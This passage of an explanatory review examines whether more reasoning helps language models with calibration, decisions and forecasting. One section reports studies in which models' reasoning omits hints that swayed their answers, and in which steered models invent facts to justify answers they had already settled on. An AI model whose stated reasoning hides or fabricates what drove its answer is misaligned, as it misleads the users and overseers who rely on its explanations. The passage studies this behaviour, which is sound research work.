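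Chegini and colleagues tested how well QwQ-32B detects unsafe text. Thinking raised the share of unsafe text it caught from 10.0% to 15.5% when they used the model's stated confidence, but lowered it from 30.6% to 16.8% when they used token probabilities. Studies that measure confidence differently can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### When confidence crosses the threshold

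With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, as before, acting pays only above a probability of 0.9. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in cases like the one at hand. After brief reasoning, it states a confidence of 0.85, and the user declines, for an expected value of 0. More thinking raises the stated confidence to 0.95 without making the answer any more likely to be right. The user now acts, and the expected value is

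0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.

The ECE has risen by 10 points, from 5 to 15. A rise in confidence of the same size, from 0.75 to 0.85, would have done no harm, since the user would have declined either way. The ECE is therefore a poor measure of the harm from overconfidence, which depends on whether the confidence crosses the threshold.

Some rises in confidence are justified. Acting gains 0.5 on average when the true probability is 0.95, and loses 1 on average when it is 0.80. If a share q of the rises from 0.85 to 0.95 is justified, and the true probability is still 0.80 in the rest, acting on all of them is worth 0.5q − (1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above two-thirds. None of these experiments measured q.

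### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably arises because reasoning can find the right answer to some questions but not others. Zeng and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same families. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in points.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) |
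|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 75.2 | 24.0 | 57.0 | 13.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 41.1 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 8.2 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 62.3 | 70.2 | 51.5 | 32.4 |

On mathematics, accuracy rose from 9.7% for Qwen2.5-32B to 65.7% for its reasoning version. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, their average stated confidence was about 85% and 90%, respectively. The reasoning model was better calibrated mainly because its accuracy rose closer to its confidence, which was already high in the original model. On obscure facts, its accuracy barely improved and its calibration got worse, partly because it rarely declined to answer. Over two sets of factual questions, Qwen2.5-32B declined 2,492 times and its reasoning version 76 times. DeepSeek-R1 also declined much less often than DeepSeek-V3, but it got more of the facts right, and its calibration improved.

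A model can also become better calibrated without becoming more accurate, if it can work out how uncertain it should be. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. They took the true chance from official life tables. Reasoning models and ordinary chat models were about equally accurate (54.2% and 52.8%), but the reasoning models were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the chat models. The study compared different models and didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so the gap may have other causes. But reasoning could plausibly help here, because a model can estimate its uncertainty by calculating the spread of lifespans.

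The models tested by Hobor and colleagues had to estimate unfamiliar statistics from memory, and more effort did not make their ranges reliable. In *SciResearch-Eval*, where the agents could run experiments, Claude Opus 5.5's ranges became much more reliable as effort increased. Access to new evidence may partly explain the different results, though the models and questions also differed.

The studies also made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues found the clearest gains when they compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, and forcing models to reason more did not reliably help. Mei and colleagues compared several levels of reasoning and found gains on some question sets and losses on others. Moving a current model from high to maximum effort is the kind of change Mei and colleagues tested.

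## Does the reasoning choose the answer or defend one already chosen?

Reasoning can improve a choice only if it can change the choice. The suspicion that a model's reasoning mainly defends an answer it has already chosen comes from research on people. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments, which would explain why people are so good at finding reasons for what they already believe. Whether language models do the same has to be tested on the models themselves.

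Those experiments test three claims that are easy to confuse: that a model's answer is predictable before the reasoning starts, that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, and that the reasoning omits something that affected the answer.

### What each claim needs

To show that an answer is predictable, researchers must forecast a model's answers to new questions from its internal activity before it starts reasoning. Even if the forecast is correct, the model may still need the reasoning to reach its answer, just as a student still has to do the algebra when a teacher correctly predicts that they will solve an equation.

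To show that reasoning has no effect, researchers must remove or alter it and find that the answer stays the same. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn this test into a score. Let p be the probability that the model gives its answer after its own reasoning, and p₀ the probability that it gives the same answer when told not to reason. Then

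necessity = (log p − log p₀) / −(log p + log p₀).

The score is 0 if removing the reasoning makes no difference, and it approaches 1 as p₀ approaches zero. With p = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.25, it is 0.86. It is nearly as high, 0.82, with p = 0.999 and p₀ = 0.99, even though the model would almost always give the same answer without reasoning. The share of answers that change is easier for a decision-maker to interpret.

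To show that a reasoning trace omits an influence, researchers must change one feature of the prompt, see the answer change with it, and find no mention of that feature in the trace. Suppose the clerk's manager adds "I'm fairly sure this one is fine", and the model switches from refusing to paying. Its trace cites the correct invoice number but never mentions the manager. The trace may still have affected the answer, because the remark may have led the model to look for reassuring details, which may then have changed its decision.

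### Unmentioned hints and broken traces

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early test of hidden influences. They added text that suggested a particular answer, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. The models' answers shifted towards that answer, but their reasoning didn't mention the suggestion. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran similar tests on reasoning models, which often acknowledged a hint in fewer than 20% of cases.

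Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a large model's reasoning affected its answers. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Without reasoning, the model could answer 82–96% of the science questions correctly, but only 28% of the algebra problems.

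The experimenters also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one problem, the model had correctly multiplied 30% by 24% to get 7.2%. After the experimenters changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6% and picked a wrong option. The reasoning traces averaged only four sentences, so the study's percentages may not apply to models that reason for thousands of tokens.

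Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the inference that reasoning is useless if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. They collected cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In every setting, at least 80% of the reasoning traces left the hint out. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In the cases where the answer changed, the reasoning had helped produce the original answer even though it didn't mention the hint.

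They also argue that many traces are incomplete rather than unfaithful. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 traces. That standard is generous, because someone making a single decision usually reads one trace. If each trace independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, sampling more traces made little difference.

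### Reading the answer before any reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for the answer inside the model. They tested five small models without reasoning training on four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. As a model processes a token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Cox and colleagues recorded these at the last token of the prompt, just before the reasoning. They averaged them separately for the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

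w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

This difference is a probe, a simple tool for predicting something from a model's activations. The more closely the activations for a new question align with w, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Its AUROC measures how well it separates "yes" questions from "no" questions.

In a separate test, the experimenters took questions the models had answered correctly and either removed the reasoning or replaced it with a misleading version. The table shows the range across the five models.

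| Questions | AUROC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the trace | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe was worst at predicting answers on logical deduction, where reasoning most improved the models' accuracy. On anachronisms, it predicted the answers almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed their reasoning. Yet a misleading reasoning trace overturned more than half of those answers, so even a predictable answer can change.

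To test whether w influences the answer, Cox and colleagues steered models by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token they generated. This usually flipped far more answers than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction. In one case, a model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

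Such neat rationalizations were a minority. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, an AI judge found false premises that supported the new answer in 47 cases, true premises that did not support it in 40, and false premises that did not support it in 108. The steering also acted on the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through an earlier decision.

Cox and colleagues tested one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUROC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering changed hardly any more answers than the unrelated direction did. They suggest that training had rewarded the model for using its reasoning well, so its answer depended more on the text it wrote than on an early leaning. But the steering method may not suit this model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026)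 left GPT-OSS 20B out of the steering tests in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they judged that this design needs a different technique.

Esakkiraja and colleagues did steer two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to use a software tool. Before the first reasoning token, a probe predicted this decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of tasks. At the strongest settings, steering flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, Qwen3-4B normally declined. When steered, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one set of tasks, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made this model use a tool. They judged that the model had invented facts or intentions to support its choice in 53 of them.

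The experimenters imposed these choices, so the traces show that a reasoning model can rationalize, but not how often it does so on its own. On the same tasks, steering made Qwen3-4B use a tool in 62% of cases when it reasoned first, but in only 29% when it answered directly. The steering acted on the reasoning as well as the answer, and the altered reasoning probably helped change the decision rather than only justify it.

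Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied whether models complied with a request or refused it when the experimenters had not steered the decision. At the first reasoning token, a probe predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84–0.95 in four reasoning models. The outcome rarely changed after the first 20% of the trace, and about 74% of the apparent changes of mind in the text came when it was already almost fixed. Switching reasoning on changed the usual response to at most 30% of requests, and no model improved at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Ri and colleagues point out that an early decision is not necessarily a failure, because some requests are clear from the start. But their results suggest that visible weighing of pros and cons is not reliable evidence that the model is still undecided.

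Probes can also mislead, because one that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, probed Qwen3.5-4B partway through its written reasoning, just before it named a wrong candidate. Their probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, which is close to chance. In a test of Qwen3-8B with other questions and a different probe, however, the final answer was easier to predict than the next option the model would mention, even before the trace had mentioned any option. The next-word problem mainly affects probes used in the middle of a trace and is less of a concern for predictions made before the reasoning begins.

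### How strong first beliefs shape the reasoning

If a model does start with a leaning, the strength of that leaning may determine how much the reasoning can do. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured a model's first belief by the probability it gave each option when it answered directly. For n options with probabilities pᵢ, they calculated the normalized entropy,

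−(Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n,

which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it finds all options equally likely. Probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.12, while 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.92.

When Mistral-7B strongly favoured an answer to a commonsense question before reasoning, its reasoning was shorter, with more support for a single answer and less argument against the others. It also tended to keep its original answer, right or wrong. When its initial preference was weak, its answers changed more often and depended more on the quality of the reasoning. Reasoning lowered its accuracy on the commonsense questions from 71.1% to 69.0%, but raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 21.7% to 34.3%.

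An efficient reasoner would also write a short, supportive trace for an easy question. It is more worrying that confident wrong answers also survived the reasoning, because those are the errors a user is most likely to act on in a one-shot decision. Wan and colleagues tested only three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, none trained as a reasoning model, so larger reasoning models may correct more of these errors.

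He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a test for entrenched beliefs that doesn't require knowing the right answers. Properly updated beliefs are a martingale, like an accurate forecast of a trace's final answer, so over many questions the starting belief should not predict the change. The Martingale Score is the slope M in the regression

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant.

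Suppose two models each assess four payment requests and give the probability that the bank details are genuine.

| Starting probability | Model A after reasoning | Change | Model B after reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The average starting probability is 0.5. To find M, we multiply each change by its starting probability minus 0.5, add up the results, and divide by the sum of the squared differences from 0.5. For model A, M is 0.07/0.20 = 0.35, since low probabilities fell and high ones rose. For model B, M is 0, although its probabilities changed by more on average.

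He and colleagues tested six models on forecasts, contested opinions and decisions about scientific papers, with three kinds of instructions. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts and 0.103 on contested opinions, where no outcome can show who was right. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. The overall average was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. A separate model estimated the beliefs from the text, so the test measures the confidence a reader would see. He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained to reason, but one such model, DeepSeek-R1, was among the six and scored above zero in all nine of its combinations.

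A model can get a positive score even when its reasoning improves its estimates. Suppose model A's initial estimates are too cautious, so that 90% of the requests it rates at 0.8 are genuine, 65% of those it rates at 0.6, and so on down the table. Its reasoning then makes every estimate more accurate, but its score is still 0.35. Reasoning about a solvable problem often has this effect, since it turns a vague but correct hunch into a firm answer. We need to know the outcomes to tell entrenchment from improvement. He and colleagues found that scores further from zero were associated with less accurate forecasts, but they could not show the same for decisions about papers.

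### When settling early makes sense

Cox and colleagues argue that a model with limited computation should reason less when it is confident, and should sometimes ignore reasoning that contradicts its first answer. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, the first answer is right 95% of the time and the reasoning is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. The first answer is right and the reasoning wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. When they disagree, the first answer is right 68% of the time. If the first answer were right only 70% of the time overall, it would be right in just 21% of disagreements, and the model should follow its reasoning.

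Some models seem to settle on an answer early mainly when the question is easy. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how soon a probe could predict the final answer with how soon another model could identify it from the written reasoning. On questions that mostly require recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, long before the text revealed the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the probe started near chance. For DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy then improved at almost the same rate as that of the model reading the text. The contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B.

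The pattern was similar when the models were asked to answer immediately and no probe was used, so it can't be explained by the probe merely detecting the next word. Backtracking and sudden realizations also appeared almost only in responses where the probe showed large shifts in belief. This is the opposite of what Ri and colleagues found for refusals, so whether a visible change of mind is genuine may depend on the kind of decision.

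On hard problems, the model often has no answer to defend until it has worked through the steps. Liu and colleagues chose three sets of puzzles, including date calculations, that Qwen3-4B solved less than 20% of the time without reasoning and more than 90% of the time with it. The clerk's question is harder to classify. As with a recall question, a plausible answer is available at once, but it may be wrong.

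### Telling rationalization from justified confidence

Reading the trace in a single case can't show whether the reasoning chose the answer or defended it, because the same argument can be either a reason or a rationalization. It is a rationalization if the model would have argued the same way had the facts been different. Suppose the probability that the supplier's details are genuine is 0.85 before the model reasons and 0.95 after. The odds rise from about 5.7:1 to 19:1, a factor of 3.35. By Bayes' rule, a trace that favours paying justifies this rise only if the model is 3.35 times as likely to write such a trace when the details are genuine as when they are false.

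If the model argues for paying in 90% of genuine cases, it must do so in no more than about 27% of fraudulent ones for its argument to justify paying. If it argues for paying in 90% of both, the trace provides no evidence, so the probability that the case is genuine remains 0.85 and the clerk should refuse. Estimating these rates requires similar cases with known outcomes.

Without such cases, the clerk can still give the model altered copies of the request. One copy could add a fact that ought to reverse the recommendation, such as a statement from the supplier's bank that the new account isn't the supplier's. If the model still recommends paying and gives new reasons, it is defending a conclusion it had already reached.

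Another copy could leave out something that shouldn't matter, such as the manager's remark. Deleting the remark is probably safer than telling the model to ignore it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models write reasoning towards an answer they had already seen. Telling the models not to reveal the answer removed some of its wording from the reasoning, but made their choice of each next word depend more on the answer. Passing both checks shows that a model responds to the right facts, but not that 0.95 is the right probability.

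## Do final decisions improve when the best choice is known?

In simulated decisions, experimenters can calculate the best choice, so they can measure regret directly instead of relying on accuracy or calibration. In the closest such test, a few hundred tokens of thinking removed most of a weak model's regret, and raising the effort further brought no detected gain. A separate experiment on biased judgments found no benefit from thinking. Neither experiment tested very long deliberation.

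### Final decisions about laboratory samples

Barazandeh and colleagues simulated the production of optical fibre and of quantum dots (semiconductor nanoparticles). A sample's quality depends on how close the process setting is to an unknown best setting. The best setting has 21 possible values, and quality falls off around it at one of two rates, giving 42 equally likely combinations. The model receives one, three or five noisy measurements and can accept the sample, reject it, or continue by measuring again or adjusting the process. With so few combinations, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability that the sample is good. Under the payoffs described earlier (1 for accepting a good sample, −1 for accepting a bad one, about 0 for rejecting), accepting is best when that probability exceeds one-half.

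All the decisions were final, but the prompt didn't state this. The model had to work out from the given cutoff time and the duration of each action that there was no time for another action. A request to continue therefore counted as a rejection, with a tiny extra penalty.

Claude Haiku 5.5, a low-cost model from Anthropic, made 1,200 of these decisions with thinking off and again at low, medium and high effort. Low-effort thinking cut its average regret from 0.268 to 0.057. The table shows how much each kind of error contributed, with the number of cases in brackets.

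| Haiku's answer | Thinking off | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to continue when accepting was best | 0.189 (265) | 0.043 (56) |
| Accepted when rejecting was best | 0.078 (94) | 0.005 (13) |
| Rejected when accepting was best | 0 (0) | 0.009 (22) |
| Asked to continue when rejecting was best | under 0.001 (767) | under 0.001 (441) |
| Chose the best final action | 0 (74) | 0 (668) |

With thinking off, Haiku responded with a request to continue in 1,032 of the 1,200 cases. About 70% of the improvement with thinking on came from fewer such requests in cases where it should have accepted, so much of the benefit came from working out that no time was left. The accounts clerk could make the same mistake by asking for more documents on the last day of the discount, which amounts to refusing to pay.

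Even with thinking, Haiku chose the best final action only 56% of the time. However, most of its errors were requests to continue with samples it should have rejected, and these errors did almost no harm.

Thinking also improved Haiku's judgment of the samples themselves. In a later test with 600 new cases, where the model could only accept or reject, its regret was still about 0.19–0.22 with thinking off and 0.07–0.08 with it on, ignoring whether answers arrived in time.

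Haiku had a lot of room to improve. On an earlier set of 240 decisions, its regret without thinking was 0.225, worse than the 0.202 it would have had by rejecting every sample. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, had a regret of only 0.062 without thinking. Thinking lowered this to 0.047, but the difference could be due to chance (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.030 to a rise of 0.001).

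Thinking also didn't help with some decisions, which the average gain doesn't show. Barazandeh and colleagues sorted new decisions by whether two simple rules gave the right answer. One rule accepts if the latest quality reading is high enough, and the other accepts if the average reading is. Where the rules disagreed, thinking raised the average value of Haiku's answers from 0.29 to 0.65, out of a possible 0.89. Where both rules were wrong, Haiku chose the best action 28% of the time with or without thinking, while Claude Opus 5.5 chose it 88% of the time. Only about 2.5% of ordinary cases were this hard, so they had little effect on Haiku's average improvement.

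Regret changed by −0.004 from low to medium effort and by +0.006 from medium to high. Neither change was distinguishable from zero.

### Better probabilities or better use of them

A model can make a bad decision because it has the wrong probability or because it applies the right one badly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divide regret accordingly:

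total regret = regret from the stated probability + regret from the choice.

The first part is the regret of someone who acts correctly on the model's stated probability. The second is the model's own regret minus that person's. Suppose the true probability that the clerk's bank details are genuine is 0.80, so paying loses $1,000 on average. If the model gives a probability of 0.95 and pays, the whole $1,000 comes from the error in its probability. If it gives 0.80 and pays anyway, the whole loss comes from its choice.

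The experimenters showed models past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and an outcome, and then a new case. They asked separately for the probability of a positive outcome and for a decision under each of nine pairs of error penalties. The table gives average regret for cases with five features, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible loss.

| Model | Thinking | Total regret | From the probability | From the choice |
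|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | none → medium | 0.034 → 0.021 | 0.015 → 0.017 | 0.019 → 0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | none → medium | 0.057 → 0.029 | 0.014 → 0.029 | 0.043 → 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none → high | 0.020 → 0.022 | 0.016 → 0.016 | 0.004 → 0.007 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low → high | 0.020 → 0.018 | 0.016 → 0.020 | 0.004 → −0.002 |

(The last figure is negative because Gemini's decisions were slightly better than its stated probabilities implied.)

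As with Haiku and Sonnet 5.5, thinking helped the models that did badly without it and made no clear difference to the one that was already doing well. It improved both GPT models' choices but not their probability estimates. The scoring may partly explain why the estimates didn't improve. The models weren't told that the true probability depended only on how many features were present, so the scoring penalized a model that sensibly relied on past cases with exactly the same features.

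In a further test, GPT-5.5 received the probability and only had to pick the action with the lower expected cost. It did so only 87–90% of the time without thinking, but reliably with medium effort. A clerk can do this step without a model by comparing the probability with the threshold of 0.9. Getting an accurate probability is harder, and this experiment provides little evidence that extra reasoning helps with that.

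### When thinking takes too long

The only drawback of reasoning discussed so far is that it uses tokens. It also takes time, and a laboratory process keeps running while the model reasons. If no answer arrives by the deadline, the system takes a preset action, which in Barazandeh and colleagues' simulation is to reject the sample.

An answer is then worth only what it adds to the preset action, and only if it arrives in time. In the paper's example, answers are worth 0.2 more than rejecting on average, and half arrive on time. Multiplying the two gives a predicted gain of 0.1. But suppose the model is slowest on the cases where its answer matters most, so that on-time answers gain 0.05 and late ones would have gained 0.35. The average is still 0.2, but the gain actually delivered is

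0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.025,

a quarter of the prediction. In general, if a share t of answers arrives on time, the prediction is too high by

t(1 − t) × (average gain of late answers − average gain of on-time answers),

which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.075.

Haiku showed this pattern on 1,200 new accept-or-reject decisions. The experimenters used the arrival time of each answer to calculate the effect of a 2.1-second deadline. Only 45% of the answers with thinking arrived in time. These gained an average of 0.051 over rejecting, while the late ones would have gained 0.251. Thinking therefore gained 0.023 per decision, less than half of the 0.049 gained by answering directly. With a one-minute deadline, thinking gained 0.161 and answering directly gained 0.050. In a repeat with 300 decisions, the late answers would again have gained more than those that arrived in time, but thinking did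 slightly better than answering directly at 2.1 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance.

Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens gained 0.53 on average, about ten times as much as those with none. This is compatible with the earlier finding that longer traces tend to be less accurate, because a correct rejection counts as accurate but gains nothing when the system would have rejected the sample anyway. Haiku accepted the sample in 63% of its longest answers and only 9% of those without thinking tokens, so it used the most tokens where it was most likely to depart from the preset rejection. This doesn't show that the extra tokens caused the larger gain, since those cases may also have offered more to gain.

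The action taken when no answer arrives in time matters as much as the deadline. If a late answer had meant accepting the sample, thinking would have delivered 0.222 less per decision than answering directly at 2.1 seconds, instead of 0.025 less. If a payment system holds a suspicious payment until a clerk approves it, the clerk loses at most the discount while waiting for the model. If the system pays automatically at noon, a correct warning at 12:01 comes too late to stop the payment.

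Deadlines can also hurt much stronger models. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 games and web tasks, such as winning an auction before bidding closes. When the clock stopped while a model was thinking, all six models compared scored higher with high reasoning effort than with low effort. Claude Opus 5 rose from 62% to 70%. When every 64 tokens used up a second, switching from low to high effort lowered Opus 5's score from 44% to 30%, but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. In one board game, Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time because it kept rechecking coordinates for 12.5 seconds, even though its reasoning mentioned the ten-second limit.

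### Six biases and 12,350 calls

In the laboratory decisions, a model could calculate its way to the answer. Kraishan tested whether thinking also helps when something irrelevant pulls a judgment in one direction. The test used 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases:

- anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it
- framing, where describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice
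- loss aversion, where losses weigh more than equal gains
- escalation of commitment, where people stick with a failing plan because they have already invested in it
- availability, where examples that come easily to mind seem more common than they are
- confirmation bias, where people favour evidence for what they already believe

Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias, and the model answered both by picking an option on a numbered scale. With n options, the bias score is

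s = k × (average option in the biased version − average option in the neutral version) / (n − 1),

where k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the answer moved in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale with k = 1, if the average answer moves from 4.0 to 5.6, the score is 1.6/10 = 0.16. The size of the score, ignoring its sign, measures how much the manipulation changed the answer.

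Kraishan compared four reasoning models with versions that answered directly. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the direct version used the same weights with thinking turned off. Thinking could not be turned off in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, so Kraishan compared them with related models. Kraishan ran every combination of model, setting and scenario version ten times, for a total of 12,350 calls.

The reasoning models' bias scores were 0.031 larger on average (confidence interval −0.010 to +0.074). This difference could be due to chance, but a substantial reduction in bias is unlikely. Bias didn't reliably fall in any model as it used more thinking tokens.

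Only anchoring showed a bias in the same direction as humans, with an average score of 0.163. Framing reliably showed the opposite bias, at −0.336. Loss aversion had the largest average in magnitude, −0.586, but scores varied widely across its five scenarios. Kraishan notes that someone who maximized expected value would also score negatively on those loss-aversion choices. Measuring bias by the size of the score can therefore treat a rational choice as biased, which weakens the overall comparison. The anchoring result doesn't have this problem, since an irrelevant number shouldn't move an estimate in either direction.

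Kraishan also asked the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This lowered the average anchoring score on all five anchoring scenarios, but only by 0.015, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). The instruction adds only one line to the prompt, so it is worth trying.

Reasoning models looked more rational in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which tested 20 models on choices between two gambles. The leading reasoning models chose almost exactly as someone maximizing the expected payoff would. Reversing the order of the options or describing gains as losses hardly affected their choices but strongly affected those of ordinary chat models. Comparisons of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference.

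These gambles come with stated payoffs and either exact probabilities or a record of past outcomes, so a model can calculate which is better. Kraishan's anchoring scenarios require estimates that can't be settled by calculation. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, although Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles and compared types of model, not amounts of thinking. Their standard also doesn't account for the size of the loss relative to what someone owns. A person facing one irreversible choice may reasonably turn down a gamble with a higher average payoff if losing would ruin them.

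### Requested and actual thinking

In Kraishan's test, the amount of thinking varied much less than the requested limits did. The table shows the average number of thinking tokens each model used at each limit.

| Model | Limit 1,024 | Limit 4,096 | Limit 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

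Raising the limit on thinking tokens eightfold increased Claude's thinking by about 40% and GPT-5.1's by almost nothing. The service that passed on the requests converted GPT-5.1's three limits into effort levels, but the model thought for about the same time at each. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Kraishan rightly analysed the tokens used instead of those requested. However, no model averaged even 2,000 thinking tokens at any setting, so no analysis of these data can show what 8,000 would do.

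Other experimenters have also had trouble controlling how much a model reasons. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school mathematics problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Its accuracy was the same at every requested length. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote robot programs under a limit of either 4,000 or 32,000 thinking tokens per request. It used a median of 387 tokens per turn under the lower limit and 420 under the higher one, so the experimenters treated the two settings as repeats of the same test.

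The models usually finished well before reaching a high limit, so raising it changed little. Hu and Wang (2026) reached a similar conclusion about effort levels in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, where two open models from OpenAI produced traces of about equal length on arithmetic at low and high effort. But when Zhao and colleagues asked the smaller model about obscure facts, the effort level affected length much more. A user who pays for maximum effort on an important decision may therefore get no more thinking than usual, and can check this from the token count on the bill.

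### Some thinking compared with more

The laboratory study also tested only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. Haiku cost $0.00055 per decision at low effort and $0.00075 at high effort. At $0.50 per million output tokens, the difference is about 400 tokens. By the same calculation, low effort used roughly 480 more tokens than no thinking. Haiku's regret fell by nearly four-fifths with the first 480 or so tokens, and the next 400 made no detectable difference.

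Together with Kraishan's results, this suggests that switching thinking on can greatly improve a final decision when a model's quick answer misses something it could have worked out, such as the time remaining or which action is best given the costs. It does little for a model that already gets these things right, and it did not reduce the influence of an irrelevant number. In both studies, modest further increases in thinking had no detected benefit. Neither study can show what happens over tens of thousands of tokens, where other experiments have found both large gains and declines.

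The lack of a measured gain at higher effort doesn't rule out a benefit that would matter when the stakes are high. The confidence interval for moving Haiku from low to medium effort runs from a fall in regret of 0.017 to a rise of 0.008. If accepting a good sample earned $1 million and accepting a bad one lost as much, medium effort could be worth between $17,000 more and $8,000 less per decision than low effort. For high effort compared with medium, the range is from $7,000 more to $20,000 less. The extra tokens cost a fraction of a cent, so whether they are worth buying at these stakes depends on whether they improve decisions, and 1,200 decisions are too few to determine that, even with exactly known answers.

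The simulated decisions also came with a list of possible states, payoffs and measurement errors. The clerk and an investor have no such list, so a model advising them must first judge what could be going on. More reasoning might improve that judgment or might add mistaken assumptions, and a test that supplies the assumptions can't show which.

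## Does more reasoning pay in forecasting and investment?

More reasoning has improved forecasts, mainly where the model could use it to find evidence. No experiment has reliably shown that it improves investment returns, but the most careful one could have detected only very large gains. In both tasks, the model isn't given a list of possible states and their probabilities. It must also answer before anyone knows the right answer, which later events reveal. For this reason, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) calls forecasting a natural testbed for reasoning.

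### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes.

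If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

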